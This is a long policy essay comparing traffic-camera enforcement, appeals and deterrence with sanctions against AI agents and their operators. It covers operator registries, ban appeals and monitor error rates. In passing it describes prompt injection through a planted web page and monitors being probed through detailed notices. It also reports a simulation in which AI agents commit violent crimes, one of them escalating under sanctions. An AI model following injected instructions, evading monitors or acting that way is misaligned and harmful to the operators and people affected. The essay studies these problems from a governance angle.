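In *2 BvR 759/10* (2010), Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) refused to take up a complaint about speed camera photographs. It agreed that a photograph showing an identifiable driver and plate intrudes on privacy, but considered the intrusion proportionate because the camera photographed only cars that reached 92 km/h in an 80 km/h zone, the pictures showed events on a public road, and the law included rules on deleting data.

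A lower court had answered the motorist's other argument by holding that officials decide whom to suspect when they set up the device, so nobody needs to decide again for each car. The constitutional court found this reasoning sound. It suits a speed threshold because, as the lower court noted, the individual case needs no further assessment at that stage. An operator who sets a spending limit for an agent likewise decides in advance what will count as a violation. The reasoning is much weaker for a classifier that labels data as sensitive, because the person who switched it on has not decided which data is sensitive.

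According to Government Technology, 25 states used photo enforcement when the Chicago case was decided, but only programmes in Arizona, California, Oregon and Colorado photographed drivers. The Missouri judges suggested that St. Louis could use such photographs to prove who was driving.

### Why owners get small fines and no points

| Place | How the state chose whom to punish | Penalty in the case | Result |
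|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Registered owner | $90 | Upheld |
| Netherlands | Registered owner | About €109, no criminal record | Upheld |
| St. Louis | Owner, presumed to be the driver | $100, with two licence points under state law | Struck down |
| Britain | Driver, as named by the keeper | £100 and six points | Upheld |
| Germany | Driver, identified from a photograph | €135 | Upheld |

Courts have tolerated charging an owner without proof of fault partly because the owner has little to lose. In a 1973 parking case, Missouri's highest court stressed that the fine was relatively small, that nobody could go to jail, and that the owner's licence was unaffected. In the St. Louis case, the same court observed that many people would not consider $100 small. It also considered the licence points in deciding to apply the stricter rules of criminal law.

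Drivers who accumulate enough points can lose the right to drive. According to WSH, a law firm that has defended camera programmes, a Florida appeal court held that the state could reasonably withhold points in camera cases because they are a personal penalty and the owner may not have been driving. Points would also give owners good reason to dispute who was driving, and the Dutch government introduced owner liability partly to avoid the hearings and paperwork that such disputes require.

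### Plates that lead to nobody, or to the wrong person

Owner liability depends on a readable, genuine plate. The New York City Comptroller estimated that missing, temporary and obstructed plates cost the city up to $54 million in fines in the first half of 2023, or 1.08 million speeding events at $50 each. About 69% of these involved missing or temporary plates. In the other 330,000 or so, the plate was obstructed. Some drivers had covered digits with tape or paint, while other plates were hidden behind another vehicle.

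The Comptroller did not publish these events as a share of the total, but the 2022 figures imply at least nine million events that year. At the same pace, plate problems would have affected roughly 24% of events in the first half of 2023. The true share was probably lower, because the cameras began running around the clock in August 2022 and so recorded more events.

The auditors found that the transportation department had done nothing about the problem before the audit. They recommended that it find the places with the most rejections, ask the police to ticket drivers there, and consult the agencies that deal with toll evasion. The department accepted all the recommendations. In March 2024 city and state agencies formed a task force to find cars with fake or obscured plates and take them off the road.

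When someone clones a plate by copying a real car's number onto another vehicle, the fines go to the real car's innocent owner. A defence for stolen plates may not help her, since her own plates are still on her car. New York compares the make and model in the picture with the registration record. This should expose a cloned plate on a different kind of car, but not on one of the same make and model.

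Misidentification can happen without fraud. In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, Nott describes a Florida man who reportedly received a citation because a scooter had illegally passed a stopped school bus. He didn't own the scooter, and its tag was unclear in the picture. The citation was withdrawn only after news coverage.

### Four possible targets for an agent sanction

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a purchasing agent. They use ten credentials to access suppliers' systems, so 20 copies share each one. One copy repeatedly places forbidden orders. A sanction could apply to that running instance, its credential, the underlying model or the company that operates it:

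| Target | Agents affected | How the penalty could be evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | 1 | Restart it or start a copy |
| Credential | 20 | Obtain a new credential |
| Underlying model | All 200, plus other customers' agents | Switch to another model or use a downloaded copy |
| Operator | 200 | Open an account under another name |

Shutting down the instance stops the orders, but it achieves almost nothing as a sanction because the company can start an identical copy with the same access and no memory of the penalty.

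Revoking the credential still works after a restart because the supplier's system enforces it. It also stops 19 copies that did nothing wrong. Giving each copy its own credential would prevent that, but the company would have to manage 200 keys.

Revocation has little effect if a replacement is easy to get. In Johnson's proposal for shared knowledge bases, an agent's identity is an access key, and losing one has minimal social consequences. New identities therefore start with few privileges. Their votes carry the least weight, they can't review other agents' work, and their contributions receive extra scrutiny. A ban then keeps the operator from full access for at least as long as a new identity takes to earn it, which might be 30 days instead of a minute. However, honest newcomers have to wait just as long.

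Acting against the model makes sense when the fault is in the model, since every new copy will have it too. Britain's Home Office did something comparable when it withdrew approval from an entire camera model. But a provider that withdraws an AI model also stops the work of customers whose agents have caused no trouble. If the model's weights are public, the provider can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

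The operator is usually the most useful target for a lasting penalty, but only if someone can find it. A company remembers a fine, has money to pay it, and can change the instructions that all 200 copies of an agent follow.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

Existing technical systems can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a service. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these systems cannot show who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose an independent registry that would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Each system would have machine-readable legal terms cryptographically attached to it. These terms would be checked as the agent acts, and the agent's authority could be revoked.

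In a simple version of such a registry, the operator could prove its identity to the registry and receive a certificate. Its agent would then sign each request with a secret key. The supplier would check the signature against the certificate, check that the certificate is not on a list of revoked ones, and store the signed request with its own record of what happened. If the agent broke a rule, the supplier would send that evidence to the registry, which would identify the operator.

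A supplier can refuse any agent without an identifier, whereas a camera can't stop a car without a plate. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. But an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may pass for a human visitor, and its operator may prefer that to registering it.

Privacy is a serious objection to an agent registry. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and learn that the person who booked a cancer screening also applied for a job. The registry could instead issue a different identifier for each service and reveal the operator's name only when there is evidence of a violation. German speed cameras similarly photograph only drivers already suspected of speeding. But the registry would still record who runs which agents, which would make it an attractive target for hackers and governments.

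A registry's workload depends on what operators must register. If a company starts 10,000 short-lived agents a day and each registration takes a clerk one minute, registering them all would take about 167 hours of clerks' time a day. Verifying the company once and letting it issue identifiers to its own agents would take far less. Even one identity check could discourage a hobbyist, so a registry might exempt agents that cannot spend money or change other people's systems.

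Forging a digital signature is much harder than copying a number plate, because the secret key never appears in public. But an attacker who steals an innocent company's key can pass off its own agent as that company's, just as a driver with a cloned plate can pass off a car as someone else's. Keys that expire within hours limit the damage, but they don't help against a shell company that registers honestly, has no assets and disappears after the first fine. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and a formal threat model and empirical testing among the open questions.

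An identifier may also lead to an operator in another country. Dutch authorities fined a Polish owner €232 for an offence by someone driving his vehicle, although Poland holds only the individual offender criminally liable, according to eucrim. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state must enforce such a fine if the owner can rebut the presumption of liability, Agence Europe reports. EU law settled that dispute, but a worldwide registry would need agreements that do not yet exist.

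### When an operator should pay for an act it did not order

An operator generally has more control over an agent than a car owner has over a friend who borrows the car, because the operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and sets the permissions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If a company gives a purchasing agent no spending limit and the agent overspends, charging the company seems fair even though nobody ordered the purchase.

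The courts' other justification, that a car owner can often recover the fine from the driver, is weaker for agents because an agent has no money of its own. The operator could claim against the model's provider if the model was at fault, though the contract may rule that out. Chicago's treatment of leased cars suggests a fairer division. The city fined the customer who controlled the car, not the dealer who leased it out. By the same reasoning, the operator should answer for permissions it set, and the provider for a faulty update that changed the agent's behaviour overnight.

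Operators also need defences like those in the Dutch law, which excuses an owner if someone used the car against his will and he could not have prevented it. Suppose an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted on a web page. The operator did not want this, but if it gave the agent access to both its payroll and the open web without a monitor, it could have prevented the harm. An operator that had used the available safeguards would have a much better defence, as would one whose agent broke a rule that nobody had told it about.

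Blycha and colleagues take the stricter view that an operator cannot excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. That is a good reason to expect precautions, but an operator can foresee a kind of harm and still be unable to prevent a particular instance. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers, which would apply even without fault, as an open question, and warn that it would impede the use of agents unless operators had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

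An agent that acts every five seconds could commit 1,000 violations in 83 minutes, and at $50 each its operator would owe $50,000. Courts accepted owner liability because the penalties were modest, which would no longer be true here. A fairer scheme would charge once for all the violations caused by the same wrong setting, or cap the total until a person has investigated.

A machine could reasonably impose a small, capped charge once it has identified the operator, provided the operator can contest it. Suspending the operator's account is closer to putting points on a licence, because it penalises the operator personally and may stop all of its work. Before an account is suspended, a person should look for evidence of what the operator itself did, such as ignoring earlier warnings or turning off a safeguard. Much of that evidence will be in the operator's logs, so a provider could require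 operators to hand it over and penalise those who refuse, as Britain does with vehicle keepers who will not name the driver. The provider should not treat a refusal as proof that the operator was at fault.

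## What appeals correct and what they reveal

An operator penalized for its agent's act needs a way to contest the penalty, especially if it could not have prevented the act. Drivers in Western Australia have a similar problem because, since October 2025, the state has used AI cameras to fine them for seatbelt offences, including those of their passengers.

### Western Australia's seatbelt fines

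Western Australia spent eight months warning drivers before it fined anyone. In that time the cameras detected more than 380,000 offences and the state sent over 65,000 caution notices, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers*. Cautions carried no fine, so few drivers had reason to contest them, and the trial could not show how well penalties would hold up on appeal. An operator that tests a monitor by logging AI agents' violations without acting on them would have the same gap in its results.

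Fines began on 8 October. The penalty for wearing a seatbelt incorrectly is at least A$550 and four demerit points. By 17 April 2026 the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, according to the motoring site WhichCar. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381 (6.3%), and the transport department withdrew 2,043. That was 60% of the challenged fines and 3.8% of the total.

WhichCar later reported that by September the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and overturned about 5,700, or 7%. If that count is comparable with the April one, the state overturned about 3,650 fines after mid-April and issued about 27,000 new ones. Some of the overturned fines were probably older ones, because reviews take time, so the April figure of 3.8% was likely to rise even for the fines already issued by then.

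Few of the reported grounds involve software misreading a picture. Some drivers were fined several times in one day, before the first notice could have reached them. According to Smy's *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*, the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said the state had waived fines for people caught in quick succession who didn't know about the cameras. The state was being lenient towards drivers who may have committed the offences.

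Many other disputes concern passengers, including children and people with disabilities. Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, a critic of the cameras, gave two examples in 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). In one, a passenger hands a dummy to a baby in the back. In the other, a passenger who is still buckled in lets the sash slip from shoulder to arm. The driver, who should be watching the road, may not notice either.

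In such cases the fine can be hard to defend even when the photograph is accurate. Drivers are legally responsible for their passengers' belts, but police had trouble proving that drivers knew the belts weren't worn properly, and dropped hundreds of cases because they saw no reasonable prospect of conviction. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said this did not mean everyone could "make up a story".

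Officials approve a fine from the image alone, so a challenge is the driver's first chance to add other information. In New South Wales, where cameras detected 126,728 seatbelt offences in 2024–25, the motoring organisation NRMA wants to let drivers nominate an adult passenger to receive the fine, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). This would spare some drivers an appeal, but not those whose passenger is a child.

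### How the minister and his critics read the figures

In *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, Bunch reports that Whitby pointed to the 3.8% and said that the vast majority of fines were accurate and that the withdrawals proved the system worked. Whitby also took the small number of withdrawals to mean that most drivers accepted they had done wrong.

Critics pointed to the 60% and argued that the state was making drivers prove their innocence. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), the opposition's road safety spokeswoman asked why the state had issued fines that prosecutors could not defend, and what it would tell the thousands of people who had simply paid.

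Neither percentage is an error rate. The true error rate could be lower than 3.8%, because the department withdrew some fines out of leniency, or much higher, because drivers may pay a wrong fine to avoid the trouble of contesting it.

The 60% applies only to drivers who asked for a review. A driver with a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt has more reason to ask than one who knows he broke the law. If the 60% applied to all fined drivers, more than 32,000 fines would have been wrong, and nothing in the published figures supports that.

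To see how little the figures settle, suppose that half of the 2,043 withdrawals corrected real mistakes and that the department was right to reject the other challenges. The total number of wrong fines then depends almost entirely on the 50,509 that nobody challenged:

| Share of unchallenged fines that were wrong | Wrong fines in total | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 1,000 | 1.9% |
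| 5% | About 3,500 | 6.6% |
| 20% | About 11,100 | 20.6% |

All three rows would produce exactly the same appeal statistics.

### Checking the fines nobody challenged

The department could narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of unchallenged fines. Suppose it drew 1,000 and found 40 that it should not have issued. The estimated error rate would be 4%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points, or between 1,400 and 2,600 wrong fines that nobody had contested. At five minutes per fine, one person could review the sample in a little over two weeks.

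The department would need to contact the drivers in the sample as well as look at the photographs again, because the photographs don't show whether a driver had a medical exemption or what the driver knew. Its reviewers should record separately whether the evidence proved the offence and whether they would have let the driver off anyway. Otherwise the new figure would mix error with leniency, as the old one does.

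After the public backlash, the state ordered a review of the fairness of the penalties. "We're not doing a review of the AI cameras," said the Road Safety Commissioner, Adrian Warner, as quoted by Page in *WA AI cameras*. He expected most of the changes from his review in 2027 or later.

Appeals can still show what is going wrong if someone records why they succeed. Gateshead Council, in the north of England, cancelled 15.5% of the 35,383 penalty notices it issued in 2024–25, and it tries to record the main reason for each cancellation. The most common reason was that the driver later produced a valid parking ticket that had not been visible in the car. An electronic record of payments might have prevented these penalties, but more careful observation would not have, because the original observation was correct.

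In Western Australia, by contrast, the police minister told Freeman that he could not say how many challenged fines the authorities were dropping, because of "the complexity of the question". A well-recorded challenge can matter more than any overturn rate. For example, the government learned of the fault in England's variable-speed cameras after one motorist disputed an offence.

### Appeals in London and other parts of England

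In England, drivers can challenge a penalty notice for parking, bus lanes or forbidden turns with the council that issued it and, if the council refuses, appeal to an independent tribunal. Most of these notices are for parking, and many come from wardens, so they are a guide to how people use appeals, not to how accurate cameras are.

London boroughs and transport authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty charge notices (PCNs) in 2024–25 (Moran, 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*). That year London Tribunals registered 48,484 appeals and decided 43,193, of which drivers won 19,625. Devon County Council's *Overturned Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs)* covers the earlier, informal stage, where the council accepted 3,307 challenges and rejected 5,090. Dover District Council had only 11 tribunal appeals in a year. Drivers won four and the council conceded one.

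| System | Penalties | Share challenged | Overturn rate | Share of penalties overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, departmental review | 53,890 | 6.3% | 60% | 3.8% |
| Devon, informal challenge | 65,500 | 12.8% | 39% | 5.0% |
| London, tribunal | 9.46 million | 0.5% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Dover, tribunal | 12,895 | 0.09% | 45% | 0.04% |

Devon is the fairest comparison for Western Australia because both rows describe a first request to the issuing body. Devon's drivers challenged notices twice as often, and although a smaller share of their challenges succeeded, the council cancelled a larger share of its notices. Either system can therefore look worse, depending on which column is compared.

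London's 45% also needs care because the authority did not contest 11,105 of the 19,625 successful appeals. Drivers won about 27% of the appeals it did contest. An authority may give up because the driver has produced new evidence, as happened in Dover's uncontested case, or because defending a small fine costs more than it brings in. The lower figure is therefore a better measure of how often an adjudicator disagrees with an authority that still believes it is right.

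### Who does not appeal

Most drivers whose first challenge is rejected do not appeal to the tribunal. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records 929 rejected formal challenges in 2024–25 but only 54 tribunal appeals, or about one for every 17 rejections. Drivers won 24 of those appeals, 17 of them because the council did not contest the case. Some drivers who did not appeal probably had good cases too, but we cannot work out how many from the success rate of those who did.

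Southend also halves the penalty for drivers who pay promptly. Suppose a driver can pay £35 now or appeal and risk paying £70. If her chance of winning is p, an appeal costs her £70 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than £35 only if p is above 50%. If the appeal also takes an hour that she values at £10, p must be above about 64%. At London's average success rate of 45%, she would do better to pay.

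A discount therefore discourages appeals from innocent people with weak evidence as well as from guilty people hoping for luck. But it also saves councils and drivers a lot of correspondence. A council could keep most of that benefit and still protect innocent drivers by letting those who lose a reasonable appeal pay the lower amount.

In Western Australia, the risk of going to court deters drivers from contesting a fine. Drivers who want a court hearing must request it before the payment deadline and before paying, according to the WA Government's *Traffic infringements*. On the WA Department of Transport and Major Infrastructure's form, they acknowledge that they may receive a summons and incur legal costs. A lawyer's bill could easily exceed A$550, although a driver close to losing her licence might accept it to avoid four points.

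Some people may not know the rules well enough to spot a mistake. In the NRMA's survey, 40% of respondents wrongly believed that New South Wales would fine both the driver and a passenger who wore a seatbelt incorrectly. These appeal counts don't record the income, age or first language of those who paid, so they can't show whether poorer or less confident drivers appeal less. An agency could ask for these details when it contacts the drivers in a random re-check.

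Paying promptly can also leave a driver worse off if a fault emerges later. Canberra had approved its cameras for phone offences but failed to add seatbelt offences to the legal document, which cast doubt on about 13,000 fines. About 6,500 drivers had already paid. Access Canberra, the agency responsible, considers their cases settled and has kept their demerit points in place. It says other drivers can ask it to withdraw the fine or can dispute it, although courts had upheld all 20 seatbelt cases contested by then.

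If an appeal exposes a fault that also affected other sanctions, an AI provider should lift every affected sanction. Lifting only those that operators had contested would create the same unfairness.

### Banned accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes enough figures to calculate the same ratios for people who lose access to its AI models. The latest figures come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones from its February 2025, August 2025 and early 2026 editions.

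| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

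These sanctions fall on account holders, not on agents. Anthropic bans people and organisations for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for opening an account from a country it does not serve. It doesn't separate accounts that run agents from accounts used only for conversation. The figures are still relevant because a ban on an account stops every agent that depends on it.

The share of bans that Anthropic reverses is a tenth of the share of seatbelt fines that Western Australia reverses, but this does not mean that Anthropic's bans are ten times as accurate. Many of the banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing. If nine in ten did, about 35% of the other 1.14 million account holders would have appealed, and Anthropic would have reversed nearly 4% of those 1.14 million bans, about the same share as Western Australia reverses of its fines.

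The change in 2026 is harder to dismiss, because bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it expanded, Anthropic may have begun giving account holders the benefit of the doubt more often, or more legitimate customers may have learned how to appeal. Anthropic gives no reasons for the reversals, but checking a random sample of unappealed bans would help distinguish these explanations.

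A company would rather hear appeals than review every ban beforehand because appeals cost far less. If each case takes ten minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the 398,000 appeals would occupy about 90 people for six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in the same time would take about 2,500 people. But with appeals, innocent account holders go without the service until someone answers them.

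This delay is the main difference from a traffic fine. A Western Australian driver who chooses a court hearing does not pay the fine first, so if she wins, she has lost only time and perhaps legal fees. A banned account holder loses access immediately and has already borne much of the penalty by the time an appeal succeeds.

### What an appeal needs

The person who hears an appeal needs the evidence as it stood when the monitor acted. For an agent, that means its proposed action, instructions and permissions, and the versions of the rule and the monitor. The provider has to save this evidence when it imposes the sanction, because the agent may have stopped running by the time anybody objects. It should keep the evidence at least until the appeal deadline. Account holders need a copy too. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose Free, Pro, Max or Ultra accounts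 Anthropic bans for breaking its usage policy can still log in and export their data.

An operator also needs to know what it is accused of. "Your account broke our terms" gives it nothing to rebut. If the notice reads "At 14:03 your agent sent payroll.csv to an address outside the company, which rule 12 forbids", the operator can reply that the address belonged to its accountant. An attacker could use a detailed reason to learn how the monitor works, so a provider might describe the act and the rule without explaining how it detected the act.

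Appeals need a deadline for the operator to object and another for the provider to answer. Western Australia's transport department has warned drivers that reviews may take up to 20 business days, according to 4X4 Australia. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can and asks for patience. That may be tolerable for a casual chatbot user, but not for a company that depends on an agent for its invoicing.

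A provider could set the second deadline according to what the sanction stops. For example, it might have a day to decide on a suspended account. If it missed that deadline, the agent could resume work with a person approving its riskier actions. The monitor would still block dangerous actions, so a late decision would not leave the agent unchecked. If the provider has good evidence that the operator is malicious, it should be able to keep the account suspended for longer, but a named person should have to make that choice.

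The monitor that imposed a sanction should not decide the appeal, because it would tend to repeat its mistake. Codex lets the monitor check an approved retry. That is acceptable for a single blocked command, because the user can do the job another way, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a company gets its account back.

A reviewer inside the same organisation is better, though not fully independent. The WA Department of Transport and Major Infrastructure's *Traffic infringements* has separate lists of officers for issuing and withdrawing fines, but officials from the department's infringement services branch appear on both. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection and investigates appeals. Such a team understands the evidence well, but it may be reluctant to conclude its own detector is faulty.

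In England outside London and in Wales, independent adjudicators hear appeals against traffic penalties. They finish a quarter of cases within seven days and more than 40% within 14, according to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). AI providers could jointly fund a similar body to hear appeals against long suspensions after an internal review has failed. It would need access to confidential logs, which providers might resist showing to outsiders.

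A successful appeal should also undo the harm as far as possible. A city can refund a fine and remove the points, but an agent's lost work may be harder to recover. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends an account when an agent is 30 hours into a 40-hour transfer of customer records. Reopening the account a day later restores the company's access, but the 30 hours of work are lost unless the provider saved the agent's files and its list of completed steps. Even then, someone has to check whether the customer records changed while the agent was stopped.

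The provider should also restore any credentials it revoked and delete the mistaken violation from the agent's history, so it doesn't count towards a later suspension. Compensation is more difficult, because a short interruption might cost one operator nothing and another a major contract. A fixed credit for each day of wrongful suspension would avoid arguments about the exact loss. It would also give the provider a financial reason to improve its monitor.

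### Who would appeal for an agent

The operator would normally bring the appeal, since it answers for the agent and bears the loss. The agent could help by finding the relevant log entries and drafting a statement. But it should not be able to file appeals on its own, because thousands of agents could contest every sanction with almost no effort and overwhelm the reviewers. Reviewers should also be cautious about the agent's account of its reasons, which could mislead them as it could a monitor.

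The operator may not know enough to appeal, just as a driver may not have seen a passenger's seat belt slip. If an employee told the agent that a customer had agreed to a transfer, that employee may be the only one who can explain why the transfer was legitimate. Sanction notices should therefore go to both the person who set the task and the person who manages the account.

Many operators won't appeal minor sanctions. If each wrongful sanction costs an operator $5 in delay and an appeal costs $20 in staff time, it makes sense for the operator to let the sanction stand, even if the monitor makes the same mistake 1,000 times a week across all its customers. A low number of appeals would then be very weak evidence that the monitor is accurate. A provider that lets software restrict agents without human review should check a random sample of those restrictions itself, whether or not anyone has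 complained.

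## Whether penalties change behaviour

Wrongful sanctions that nobody contests do harm beyond the operators' losses. A penalty gives people a reason to obey a rule only if violators receive it more often than people who comply, so each wrongful penalty slightly weakens that reason.

### The incentive to comply

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. Someone considering breaking a rule weighs the gain against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The calculation must also include wrongful penalties, because they mean that people who obey can expect some penalty too.

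Suppose a violation is worth B to the violator. The enforcer penalises violators with probability d and innocent people with probability f, and the penalty is F. On average, violating brings B − dF and complying brings −fF. Complying is the better choice if:

(d − f)F > B

The left-hand side is the incentive to comply. If d = 0.30, f = 0.05 and F = 100, the incentive is (0.30 − 0.05) × 100, or 25. Without wrongful penalties it would be 30, so they reduce it by a sixth. Someone who stands to gain 27 from a violation would therefore commit it, but would comply if the enforcer never penalised the innocent.

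| Chance a violator pays (d) | Chance an innocent person pays (f) | Penalty (F) | Incentive to comply | Average cost to an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 200 | 50 | 10 |

Doubling the penalty doubles the incentive, but it also doubles what innocent people pay. A good appeal system raises the incentive while reducing what innocent people pay. If appeals overturned 60% of wrongful penalties and no correct ones, f would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and the incentive would rise to 28.

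Agent monitors vary widely by this measure. If each block in Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code had carried a fine of 100, the incentive to stay within the user's limits would have been (0.190 − 0.198) × 100, or −0.8. Anthropic measured a d of 0.83 and an f of 0.004 on its own employees' sessions, so the same fine would produce an incentive of 82.6.

The theory assumes that people have some idea how likely a penalty is and that they mind paying it. Both assumptions can fail for drivers, and the second may fail completely for an AI agent.

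### Speeds and crashes near cameras

The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010) covered 35 studies. Compared with control areas, average speeds fell by 1% to 15% and the share of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65%. Crashes near cameras fell by 8% to 49%, and fatal or serious-injury crashes fell by 11% to 44%.

None of the studies randomly assigned cameras to roads. Authorities tend to install them where many crashes have recently happened, and crashes at such places often become less frequent even without cameras. The consistent direction of the results is fairly good evidence that speed cameras help, but the wide ranges make it hard to say how much.

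The case for red-light cameras is weaker. Houston switched off its cameras after voters rejected them in a 2010 referendum. *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) used 12 years of police accident records to study the effect, and found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents without reducing the total number of accidents or injuries. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a fine is less likely to hit crossing traffic, but the car behind may hit her.

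Houston's drivers responded to the threat of a fine, but their response carried a risk of its own. The same could happen with agents. An operator penalised whenever its agent deletes the wrong file might tell the agent never to delete anything, and copies of sensitive data would then pile up.

*Citizen Cameras for Safer Streets* (Kockelman) reports that speeding at fixed camera locations in New York had fallen by 73% by December 2021. Injury crashes also fell more on streets that gained cameras in 2019 than on similar streets without them. The 73% applies only at the cameras, where some drivers brake and then speed up again.

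Kockelman also reports that more than half of the vehicles that received a notice between 2014 and 2021 never received another. She takes this as a sign that most drivers respond to a single small fine, but the same pattern could occur without any deterrence. If notices went out at random, averaging one per vehicle over the period, and had no effect on driving, about 58% of the vehicles that received any would receive exactly one. In addition, more than 40% of New York's violations involved vehicles registered outside the city, and some of those vehicles may seldom return.

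Western Australia's warnings-only period offers a test of cameras without fines. Between February and August 2025, phone offences detected by the camera trailers fell by nearly 60% and seatbelt offences by 34%, according to the Western Australian Government's *Safety camera enforcement to start 8 October*. Phone offences detected by fixed cameras fell by 33% and seatbelt offences by 41%.

The government had no comparison group of drivers not exposed to the cameras and did not publish how many vehicles the cameras checked each month, so some of the fall in detected offences could reflect fewer checks. If most of the fall was real, drivers changed their behaviour before they could be fined, perhaps because they learned from a letter that the cameras worked or because they knew fines were coming. An operator could likewise send notices for a few months before imposing any sanctions.

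### Likely penalties and large ones

Drivers respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine. Under the formula, which multiplies the two, a fine of 100 with a 30% chance of being caught would deter as well as a fine of 300 with a 10% chance.

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records covering the driving histories of more than a million cars. It compared drivers on either side of the speeds at which a ticket or a higher fine applied, and tracked drivers before and after a ticket. After a ticket, drivers' rate of speeding fell by a third and re-offending fell by 70%. Higher fines added little. Drivers who paid €35 were as likely to obey the limit afterwards as those who paid €70, Traxler says in the Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*. He explains that a ticket teaches drivers that the camera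 does lead to a fine, which in the formula raises their estimate of d.

Queensland raised its speeding penalties in July 2022. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras shortly before the change with those caught shortly after. In most speeding bands, only the fine rose, and the paper found no clear fall in re-offending. For driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the demerit points from one to three. Re-offending in that band fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%.

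A driver who gets twelve points in three years can be suspended, so the extra points may explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate their effect, because the fine in that band rose by 136%, compared with 41% to 68% in the other bands studied. The extra points also led more owners to name somebody else as the driver when a mobile camera caught the car, which suggests that some were avoiding the penalty.

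Losing a licence seems to change behaviour by itself. Germany suspends drivers for a month if they commit a series of speeding offences within 365 days. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) compared drivers on either side of that cutoff and found that a suspension reduced re-offending within a year by 20%. Only a small part of this reduction came from keeping drivers off the road, so most of it must have come from drivers changing how they drove once they got their licences back.

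These results all depend on a driver who remembers the penalty and wants to avoid another. An agent may do neither.

### Sanctions in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested directly whether sanctions deter AI agents. They work for CoordX, which develops software that lets organisations keep a shared, signed record of their agents' actions. They rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation of a town run by AI agents, with ten agents that all used the same Grok model. They chose Grok because its agents had been among the most violent in the original.

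In each game hour, every agent took a turn in which it could work, talk, vote or move around the town. It could also punch, intimidate or steal from another agent, or set fire to a building. The researchers counted these four acts as crimes.

The first study tested whether keeping a record alone would reduce crime. Towns averaged 12.3 crimes per run with no enforcement and 8.7 when every action left a signed record that nobody used. That difference means little, because there were only three runs of each kind and the runs without a record ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. When the software blocked all four types of crime, no crimes occurred, although one of the three towns collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one town used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

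The second study added sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and if the report was proven, the offender lost Influence, a score that determined its pay. In one version, a report's chance of being proven matched the share of crimes of that type that lead to legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. Each version had five runs of three game days each.

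| Enforcement | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Sanctions, proof from the record | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Criminal acts refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher with sanctions than without, but almost all of it came from one agent, Anchor. Its profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than something to avoid. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions were in force. Few of them received a sanction, so they may have been responding to the description of the rules in their prompts.

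The increase in Anchor's crimes may be due to chance. Runs under identical rules differed widely, and the towns with proof from the record had from two to 123 crimes. Sanctions also had little opportunity to work, since few victims walked to the police station and only 4% to 6% of crimes led to a sanction.

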